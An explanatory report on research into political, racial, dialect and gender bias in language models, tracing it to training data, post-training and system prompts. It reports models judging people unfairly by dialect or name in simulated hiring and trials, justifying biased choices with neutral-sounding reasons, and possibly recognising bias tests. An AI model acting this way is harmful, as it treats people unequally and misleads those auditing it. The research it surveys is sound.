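In the same kind of test, the models also made different decisions about people depending on their dialect. The jobs they linked least with African American English, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly require a degree, while those they linked most with it included cook, guard and soldier. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models favored conviction in 68.7 percent of cases for African American English and 62.1 percent for Standard American English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over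 life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for Standard American English. No court works like this, but the experiment shows that a difference in grammar was enough to change the outcome. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text showed that a general bias against dialects or errors did not adequately explain the results.

Hofmann and colleagues also conclude that the models' stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people, including those from the 1930s. That comparison is shaky because the people in those surveys chose adjectives for a named group, while the models reacted to tweets.

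The researchers argue that human feedback did not change the dialect effect because developers know to filter out open racism and raters know to mark it down, but the usual training examples don't teach equal treatment of dialects. Other studies point to problems at both stages of training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that African American English makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents in major datasets, and that automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it disproportionately. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, which stand in for human raters during post-training. These models matched human preferences less accurately on texts in the dialect, by 4 percent on average, and often scored such texts lower. A chatbot trained with such a reward model can learn the prejudice during post-training.

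Newer models still show the effect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, put yes-or-no questions about matched texts to 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models called the writer hireable 30.5 percentage points less often when a self-introduction was in African American English. All 19 models showed this gap, and it was statistically significant in 14. Ratings of professional tone fell by 77 points, but a human reader might also call an informal text less professional without thinking less of its writer. The 18-point fall in ratings of intelligence is harder to justify. The test used only 15 pairs of introductions, so the size of these gaps may differ in real applications.

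Language models can show more dialect bias when they compare people directly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. Showing both dialect versions of a tweet together increased DeepSeek-V3's bias by 52 percent on average. Employers make similar comparisons when they rank applicants. Training Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions equal scores reduced the gap for only about half the traits.

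Telling the models which dialect they were reading did not remove the bias and often increased it. The team says this contradicts the earlier finding that models are more positive when a prompt is explicit, but both results could be right, because the earlier prompts named African Americans and the new ones named a dialect.

Chatbots can also disfavour African American English in their own writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six downloadable models were more likely to continue a text in Standard American English, even when the text was in African American English. The tendency was strongest with constructions such as "ain't nobody".

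### Changing the name on a résumé

When researchers change the applicant's name instead of the dialect, the results often go the other way. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models real job postings and pairs of applicants identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, a larger gap than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with large American employers.

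None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two others did so more weakly, and four showed no reliable gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap on race or sex.

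These gaps may be larger in practice. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models treated the groups about equally when given simple hiring prompts that warned against discrimination. They then added details an employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and the differences always favoured Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. Removing names was not enough to prevent this, because membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college could produce the same kind of bias.

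*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on résumés that were identical except for male or female names. The models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. Some models offered women about 89 cents for every dollar they offered men with the same résumé.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found a pay gap against women, though a much smaller one. Five mostly older models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, and their estimates were 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher on average for the male versions. The male versions also used different descriptions, with words like "technical" where the female versions had words like "understanding", because people often describe men and women that way. When the team kept the descriptions identical, the male name,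 title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert.

The findings on race also have exceptions. Keita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model scored women higher but Black men lower. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), job advertisements with subtly exclusionary wording lowered scores by 1.60 points out of ten for Black candidates and 0.68 for White candidates. The study measured both a recruiter's recommendation and a simulated job seeker's interest. A drop in interest could reflect a reasonable guess about how a Black reader would react to the wording.

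### Is this over-correction?

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and that better methods have since brought some of them back towards it. Törnberg suggests the push would be so specific because anyone can check whether a model prefers Emily to Lakisha, which gives companies a strong incentive to train against that result. In his tests, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable, by 3.1 points on average, and people with Arab names by 7.6. Yet most of the models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined and less warm.

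This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The apparent reversal between generations depends on a single model from 2023. A proper test would give the same résumés to a base model and to the assistant made from it, and none of these hiring studies reports that comparison. Training documents also contain decades of discussion of hiring discrimination, including the lists of names that Gao's team used, so a model might recognize the test and give the approved answer. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because the gaps they measured grew when the prompts looked less like a test.

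Favouring an applicant for having a Black or female name is unequal treatment, whatever the cause. It may offset discrimination elsewhere, but an employer who uses the model hasn't chosen that policy and may not know about it.

### What passing a bias test shows

GPT-4 did very well on standard bias tests in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024). On questions that could prompt a stereotyped answer, 98 percent of the time it correctly answered that there was not enough information. But when the team asked it to write "black" or "white" next to each word in a list, in one example it matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

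That example is weaker evidence than it looks. The instruction forces a choice, as the Political Compass does, and "black" has gloomy associations unrelated to race. The bias was smaller, but still present, with African names. Psychologists also disagree about what the human version of the test measures. The model's decisions are better evidence. When GPT-4 had to recommend one job for a Black candidate and another for a White candidate, it was more likely to suggest the secretarial job for the Black candidate and the executive job for the White one.

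More recent evidence supports the same conclusion without using word lists. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more than any other model in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, but Kondapally and colleagues found that it rated African American English lower on almost every trait. An audit that only swapped names would have missed this prejudice, or even suggested that the model was biased the other way. Passing a bias test is therefore little evidence about cues or tasks that the test didn't include.

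Reading a model's stated reasons doesn't solve the problem either, because models in the experiments by Karvonen and Marks justified biased choices with neutral-sounding explanations. The researchers got better results by finding the patterns of internal activity that differ between racial groups and between the sexes, then setting them to a midpoint while the model ran. This kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which an employer using ChatGPT or Claude as an ordinary customer doesn't have.

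## How much of the slant comes from the training data?

Training documents probably account for much of chatbots' slant, but nobody can yet say what percentage. Among models whose training documents are public, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones at every stage of training, and the models mostly lean the same way. An experiment with Chinese state media also showed that adding documents to a model's training data can change its political answers. Chatbots that search the web can pick up further slant from the pages they read while answering.

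### Left and right in the documents

Outsiders don't know exactly what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their models on. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three families of smaller models with public training data. It uses families that don't share training datasets so that one common source could not explain a common lean.

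These collections are too large to analyse in full. The main one for OLMo 3 is about four terabytes, for example. The team therefore drew random samples of roughly 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each pre-training collection, excluding code and mathematics. For OLMo 3, they could also examine two sets of post-training data, one of example conversations and one of answers ranked by preference. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and the team used Gemma's label when the two disagreed. "Neutral" covered both documents with no political content and political documents that took no clear side.

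| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Last part of pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
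| Ranked answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Most training text has nothing to do with politics. Even in The Pile, only about one document in 16 leaned left or right. The post-training sets contain even less political text, but that text is much more lopsided. The example conversations amount to less than a thousandth of the size of Dolma 3, but developers assemble them deliberately and use them late in training, so the internet alone doesn't explain an imbalance of six to one.

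The labels are imperfect. On news articles that people had already rated, the two models correctly identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. On a small set of documents from Dolma, they correctly identified 89 percent of the right-leaning documents and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues conclude that they may have undercounted left-leaning documents, in which case the true imbalance is larger.

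Mistakes on neutral documents could have the opposite effect. Most documents in the two test sets were political, whereas about 19 in 20 documents in the training data are neutral. Even if the models rarely mislabelled neutral documents, those mistakes could make up a good part of the few percent they labelled left or right. Sakhawat and colleagues found a tendency to label neutral articles as left-leaning, which would inflate the count on the left.

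In a second check that did not use a language model, the team counted news articles in three of the pre-training collections by the outlet's known leaning and again found more from left-leaning outlets. The direction of the imbalance is therefore well supported, but the exact ratios are less certain.

### Do models take the same positions as their documents?

The team compared models with their training data by scoring both on eight policy areas: environmental protection, social welfare, a liberal society, law and order, an open foreign policy, free-market economics, restrictive migration policy and tight public finances.

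GPT-5.4 mini judged which documents supported a policy and which opposed it. The score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the total of the two. For example, if 300 documents support more welfare spending and 100 oppose it, the score is (300 − 100) / 400, or 0.5. A score of 1 means every document with a position supports the policy, and −1 means every one opposes it.

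To test the models, the team used 239 statements from voting quizzes in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare three days a week. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negation and a version with the opposite meaning, combined each version with 12 instructions and collected 30 answers each time, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model scores near 1 if it reliably agrees with a policy and near 0 if it keeps switching between agreement and disagreement. With so many versions, a single change of wording affects the result much less than it did in the Political Compass tests, although the method still scores only agreement and disagreement.

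The models generally supported more welfare, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. They opposed free-market economics, restrictive migration policy and tight public finances. The document scores followed a very similar pattern. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with its data, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. OLMo 3 had correlations of 0.91 and 0.92 with its pre-training data and 0.96 with the example conversations. Pythia had the weakest correlation, at 0.66, but its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.93, which is compatible with no relationship.

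A correlation of 0.88 describes how closely two rows of eight numbers move together, not the percentage of the slant that comes from the data. With only eight policy areas, one or two unusual ones can change it a lot. For Falcon 2, the plausible range was 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of OLMo 3, so they aren't independent confirmations. Correlation also ignores size, so a model's positions could be much stronger than those in its documents and still match their pattern perfectly.

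A bigger problem is that the positions expressed in the four pre-training collections are nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon 2's answers would therefore probably match OLMo 3's training documents about as well as its own. A lean common in English writing, and perhaps also among the people who build models, could produce the same correlations in several ways. Ceron and colleagues say they have shown an association, not a cause.

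OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction before post-training, although its answers were weaker and less consistent, as base models' answers usually are. The positions in the example conversations were significantly stronger than those in the pre-training documents in five of the eight policy areas, and those in the ranked answers were significantly stronger in three. Post-training seems to have strengthened an existing lean in this family. But OLMo 3 is the only one of the three with public data for every stage, and the tested version is small, so ChatGPT or Claude may have developed differently.

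### Chinese state media in the training data

Governments that control the press may influence chatbots they neither own nor regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) tested this in six studies, five of them about China.

They first looked for state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages in 167 languages. They compared its pages with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles that one text had probably been copied from the other, or both from a third.

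About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share rose to between 3 and 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked only official sites would miss most of the text.

The team also reports that there were 41 times as many matching pages as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair, because it includes copies of state media across the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers also searched for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio was still 12.

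Commercial companies don't reveal whether they train on the same pages, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers picked 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave the first ten words of each to several GPT and Claude models. Each model completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as it completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The material was therefore probably in the models' training data, though memorising a phrase doesn't mean it affects answers to other questions.

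The third study tested that effect directly. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had seen very little Chinese text, and continued its pre-training on one of three kinds of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
- random web pages from CulturaX that did not match state-coordinated media.

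They gave every version the same post-training in English and asked 144 questions about China. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra Chinese documents. If the documents had no effect, this would happen about half the time. With only 6,400 scripted articles added, it happened almost 80 percent of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The other two kinds of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so.

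The differences were clear in individual answers. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original version and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both said yes. The version trained on 64,000 unscripted news articles said no and called the political system a hybrid. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said China is a democratic country.

The effect also carried over to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese and less to Korean, consistent with how many tokens each shares with the simplified Chinese of the articles. This suggested a way to look for the same influence in commercial models, whose training outsiders can't change. If Chinese state media had affected these models, they should answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English.

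### Comparing answers in different languages

In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that the nine research assistants rating them could not tell which language each had come from. The raters judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, about what guessing would produce.

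When language models judged the answers, the gap appeared in all four models tested and was wider in the larger ones. The Chinese answers were judged more favourable in 84.0 percent of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

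The last study covered 37 other countries. At least 70 percent of the speakers of each country's official language live in that country, so local media probably supply much of a model's training text in that language. Where the press was less free, the models described governments more favourably in the local language than in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

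Those comparisons alone leave other explanations open. People who write in Chinese may, on average, think better of China's government than people who write in English, even when nobody gives them a script. A company may also post-train its model differently in each language, and countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in many other ways. In the Llama experiment, the researchers chose the documents and kept the rest of the training the same, so the documents must have caused the differences between the versions. The scripted articles also shifted the answers further than the matched news articles did, so the choice of topics can't explain the whole effect.

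But the experiment can't show how large the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude. The Chinese documents came late in Llama's training, and recent text tends to influence a model more. Llama's training data also included little other Chinese text to dilute them. The figure of almost 80 percent measures how often the answers were more favourable, but not by how much. A better test would be to train many large models from scratch on different mixes of documents, which Waight and colleagues call prohibitively expensive.

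They concede that no single study is decisive and argue that state media control explains all six results best. That seems right for the models they tested. The text is in the public data, adding it to a model's training changes the answers, and commercial models can recite some of it, and their answers differ between languages as predicted. The main results come from models that are now old, but the team repeated three of the studies with the newest models available at publication. Hu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 and partisan posts also suggests that training data can slant a model's output.

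Even for China, slant can come from more than the training documents. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99 percent of the prompts, in English as well as in Chinese. DeepSeek's choices or Chinese regulation may explain part of that difference, since a model can also develop a preference for one country over another in post-training.

Waight and colleagues think state media's influence on foreign chatbots has so far been indirect and unintentional, but they worry that this will change. State-owned outlets often publish without a paywall, while independent newspapers increasingly charge readers, and some are suing to stop AI companies from using their work without paying. Whenever a newspaper withdraws its articles, state media make up a larger share of what remains. A government can also influence chatbots abroad without access to any AI company, by publishing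 a lot of consistent text for the companies' crawlers to collect.

### Pages that a chatbot reads while answering

When a chatbot searches the web, even a site that appeared after its training can influence the answer. In September 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of seven chatbots during the American midterm campaign. Its analysts looked for "pink slime", a nickname for partisan websites that imitate local newspapers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. In 7.7 percent of answers, such a site was the only source named in the answer itself. Only one answer described a site as partisan.

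A voter who saw The Alaska Independent or The Alaska Navigator named under a chatbot's summary could easily take either site for an ordinary local paper. The Alaska Independent registered its web address in May 2026, and a local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, reported that an organisation called American Independent Media was behind it. The Juneau Independent also traced The Alaska Navigator to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans.

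The audit's analysts wrote their questions about candidates and issues that 12 of these sites had recently covered, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), so the result doesn't show that chatbots cite such sites in half of all election answers. A question about a national issue, which hundreds of established newspapers cover, might give a very different result. Most answers from AI search tools don't depend heavily on news sites anyway. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models, only 9 percent of which led to news sources of any kind.

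ChatGPT cited partisan lookalikes most often, in 17 answers (70.8 percent), and Grok least often, in 7 (29.2 percent). That gap is fairly large, but with 24 answers per chatbot, the smaller differences between the chatbots in the middle could easily be chance.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it benefits if people distrust the sources that chatbots use. NewsGuard chose the questions and the sites, and nobody has independently repeated the audit, though its commercial interest is no reason to think that it miscounted. The audit also counted citations and did not measure slant. An answer that cites a partisan site may be partisan because it adopts the site's description of a candidate, or it may only take the date of a debate from the site.

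Ordinary search engines have similar trouble with sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported on another test, conducted by NPR and NewsGuard. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results linked to them, but chatbots failed less often than search engines. The two failure rates aren't strictly comparable. A chatbot could fail by repeating a false claim or by not challenging a false premise, while a search engine failed only if the relevant links on its first page contained only false information. The result is encouraging for chatbots because they failed less often under a stricter standard.

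Slant from retrieved pages is also easier to find and fix than slant from training. A user can open the links, and a company can drop a site from its search results without retraining the model. Removing the influence of particular documents from a trained model is much harder and can damage its quality.

### Is a skewed corpus a biased one?

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers in NewsGuard's election audit and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. The analysts suggest that this may be less because of any political preference in the chatbots than because the left-leaning sites published far more. Training data could be skewed in a similar way. A campaign group can publish thousands of pages while most voters publish none, so a collection of documents may represent published writing accurately but not public opinion. Whether to call it biased depends on which it is meant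 to represent.

Equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents would be a simple but strange standard for training data, because the two groups often cover different subjects. Both cover the federal government, climate protection and China. But in the samples Ceron and colleagues examined, left-leaning documents focused more on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones more on taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Deleting left-leaning documents until the numbers matched would remove information about housing as well as opinions about it.

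The ratios also combine disagreements about values with differences in accuracy, and the method can't separate them. The labelling scheme treats support for environmental protection as left-leaning, so a report that documents how a chemical poisons a river and recommends a limit on it could count towards the imbalance even if everything in it is correct. On another subject, the better-supported position may be labelled right-leaning.

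Ceron and colleagues write of "stances" rather than "bias" because people tend to assume that a bias needs correcting. They want developers to document what is in the training data, so that others can trace a model's behaviour back to it, but they don't ask for equal balance. Their request is sensible whichever standard one prefers, though a developer who followed it would still have to decide what to do about a ratio of 1.77.

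The word "bias" fits the Chinese case better. The government orders some articles and suppresses others, so the documents don't represent what Chinese people would write if they were free to. One can recognise that distortion without deciding where the political centre lies. Nobody directs English-language writing in the same way, although the choices of publishers and AI developers affect which parts of it end up in training data.

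A skewed collection also doesn't have to produce one-sided answers. The Dolma 3 sample contained more than 10,000 right-leaning documents, and the full collection contains far more, so a model trained on it has plenty of conservative arguments to learn from. In the Swedish election study, all six chatbots usually argued for whichever side the user requested. When the user hasn't chosen a side, the arguments a chatbot presents depend partly on its training documents, but the company can change that default.

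## How much comes from the companies that build the models?

AI companies choose the training documents, write the rules for post-training and can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. On 1 December 2026, US Vice President JD Vance accused the creators of nearly every major AI model of holding progressive, secular views and building them into the answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Molloy replied in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* (2026) that Elon Musk is the only owner people have caught doing this, and that Vance seems to make an exception for him.

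Vance and Molloy both refer to deliberate steering. A company's raters and rules can also bias a chatbot unintentionally, and a model can infer its maker's views and answer accordingly. Researchers who compare models with their makers usually can't tell these causes apart.

### Do models match the regions they come from?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. Requests were simple, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", so the models could hedge. In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and rated what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative"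 to "very positive". Claude, for example, rated its description of Snowden as neutral. The researchers also tagged each figure with causes that person supported or opposed, such as free markets or the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags.

Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively high, while models from Arab countries rated such people relatively low. The contrast was stronger when both the region and the language differed. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models did in Chinese. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher.

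These results match what many people would expect, but they don't show who or what caused them. Suppose a Chinese model describes Chinese leaders favourably. Its developer may have collected more Chinese web pages, including copies of state media like those Waight and colleagues found. The staff and raters who worked on post-training may hold views common where they live. The law may require such answers, or the company may think its customers want them. Any of these would produce the same ratings. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes, because most developers reveal too little about how they build their models.

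The regional averages also mix languages, since each model is counted only in the languages it supports. Comparing companies within one country, in one language, avoids that problem. Alibaba and Baidu work under the same Chinese laws, but Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model was more favourable to those associated with central planning. The team suggests that Baidu designs its model for customers in China, while Alibaba wants Qwen to do well on international leaderboards. If so, the difference has more to do with commercial aims than with political beliefs.

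Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures and xAI's Grok the least, which fits Musk's reputation. But in this test, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini. This grouping suggests that owners' politics alone don't explain chatbots' political leanings. The test used Grok 1.5, an early version that predates the changes to Grok's instructions that made news in 2025.

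The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the study. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be relatively small in isolation (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

### Testing models before and after post-training

A better way to find the responsible stage is to test the same model before and after post-training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) did this with seven pairs of small models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. The researchers wrote 79 short stories about disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. One government says the pilot made a navigation error, and the other says the incursion was deliberate. The researchers inserted different pairs of countries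 and asked the models which country, A or B, had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' order, so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't look like a preference for a country.

The researchers measured each model's preference from the probabilities it computed for "A" and "B", rather than by counting its answers. They expressed the preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. Zero means no preference, and a positive number here means the model favours China.

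Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its base model scored −0.15, which corresponds to odds of 0.86 to 1, or a 46 percent chance of choosing China. The researchers could not distinguish this from neutral. The finished model scored +2.91, which corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1, or a 95 percent chance. To find the size of the change, one divides the final odds by the initial odds, which gives about 21. (The study's summary describes an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is where Qwen ended up.)

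| Chinese model | Log-odds before post-training | Log-odds after | Odds of favouring China, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 0.86 to 1, then 18 to 1 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.23 to 1, then 0.90 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | 0.78 to 1, then 1.19 to 1 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.63 to 1, then 0.49 to 1 |

All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04, so six of the seven models shifted towards their makers' side. This suggests a pattern, but if each model were equally likely to shift either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives a stronger result (p = 0.032). Qwen is the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

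Two of the six are doubtful. GLM's base model behaved so differently from the others that the researchers suspect the company had already trained it on some instructions. Mistral's base model gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 0.04 percent, so their ratio is weak evidence of what it would normally write. Without these two families, the count is four out of five. "The maker's side" also fits Mistral, a French company, only loosely, because its finished model disfavoured France when the stories were in English and favoured it only when they were in French.

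The evidence for Qwen is stronger. The researchers repeated the test with invented countries, about which Qwen can't have learned any facts, and it rated Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. On one version of the question, a system message telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible cut its preference from about 22:1 to about 4:1, so the company's default instructions could hide some but not all of the slant.

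But the size of the preference depends heavily on the test. When the researchers let the models write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, Qwen's odds fell from 18 to 1 to 2.3 to 1, and its actual choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. Google's Gemma instead became much more biased against China. People normally read a chatbot's written answers, so the 18 to 1 figure probably exaggerates what a Qwen user would notice.

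The main results also use only 31 of the 79 stories. The researchers dropped the rest because too many models failed to switch countries when asked who acted less justifiably instead of who acted more justifiably. The effects went in the same direction with a looser filter that kept 75 stories. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so ChatGPT or Claude could behave differently. The stories left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, the topics on which a Chinese company would have the strongest reasons to control the answers.

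Even if post-training caused all of these shifts, it's unclear whether anyone intended them. Bladon and Bent point out that training for another purpose, such as making a model more helpful or changing what it refuses, could shift its view of countries as a side effect. Raters could also shift it unintentionally by giving higher scores to answers that sound reasonable to them. The companies haven't released enough about their methods for outsiders to tell whether the shifts were deliberate.

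### Can the documents and post-training both be responsible?

The title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* overstates the evidence. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 already leaned towards certain policies before post-training, and Waight's team changed a model's answers about China by adding documents to its training data. Humans and data are also hard to separate, since post-training uses data and humans choose the pre-training documents.

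The studies' results are easier to reconcile because they measured different things. Ceron's team asked about policies such as free childcare, which many documents argue for or against, and a base model can pick up a leaning from those arguments. Bladon and Bent used stories that stay the same when the countries swap places, so the stories give no reason to favour either country. To score above zero, a model must have a general tendency to take one country's side. A base model could easily absorb arguments for welfare spending without acquiring that tendency.

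A multiple-choice test may also miss a base model's leaning, because the letter the model puts after a question may have little to do with how it would write about China at length. Waight's team asked their questions only after post-training Llama, so their experiment doesn't show that the base model would have failed a test like Bladon and Bent's. Post-training may have made an existing leaning visible. Bladon and Bent say they can't rule this out in general, although they think Qwen's result looks more like a new preference.

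Their own data contain a hint that documents matter. All seven base models were somewhat more favourable to China when the stories were in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81 in log-odds, and the finished models did not differ reliably from the base models in this. This pattern would be expected if Chinese-language documents had a modest effect before post-training.

Post-training most likely strengthens some leanings and creates others. OLMo 3's policy positions were there from the start and became more consistent, while Qwen's preference for China was nearly undetectable in the base model and strong afterwards. Nobody can assign a percentage to each stage, because the same post-training would probably have different effects on models that had learned from different documents, so the two contributions don't simply add up. Researchers could learn more by running both kinds of test on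 a model whose developer releases a copy after every stage, as Bladon and Bent suggest doing with OLMo.

### Grok's changing instructions

System prompts are easier to study than post-training, because researchers can swap the instructions and ask the same questions again. The New York Times did this with Grok in 2025. xAI had published earlier versions of the prompt, and reporters used the developer interface to test them on 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago.

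The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how different prompts changed Grok's answer when it was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from May, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics". In June, Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, xAI had instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and with that prompt Grok said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

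Fortune (2025) reported that the new instructions also told Grok to assume some media information was biased. Around the same time, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). These figures show the direction of the changes but not how far left or right Grok ended up.

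xAI also sold businesses a version called "Unprompted Grok", without the public version's political instructions. It gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Together with the timing of Musk's complaints, this is strong evidence of deliberate steering. It is much more direct than the match between models and regions, because the wording of the instructions is public and changing it changed the answers.

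However, xAI could not steer Grok precisely. In early July, after xAI had instructed it to be politically incorrect, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. The company presumably wanted a chatbot that would offend liberals, but a few words in a prompt can affect thousands of answers that nobody has checked.

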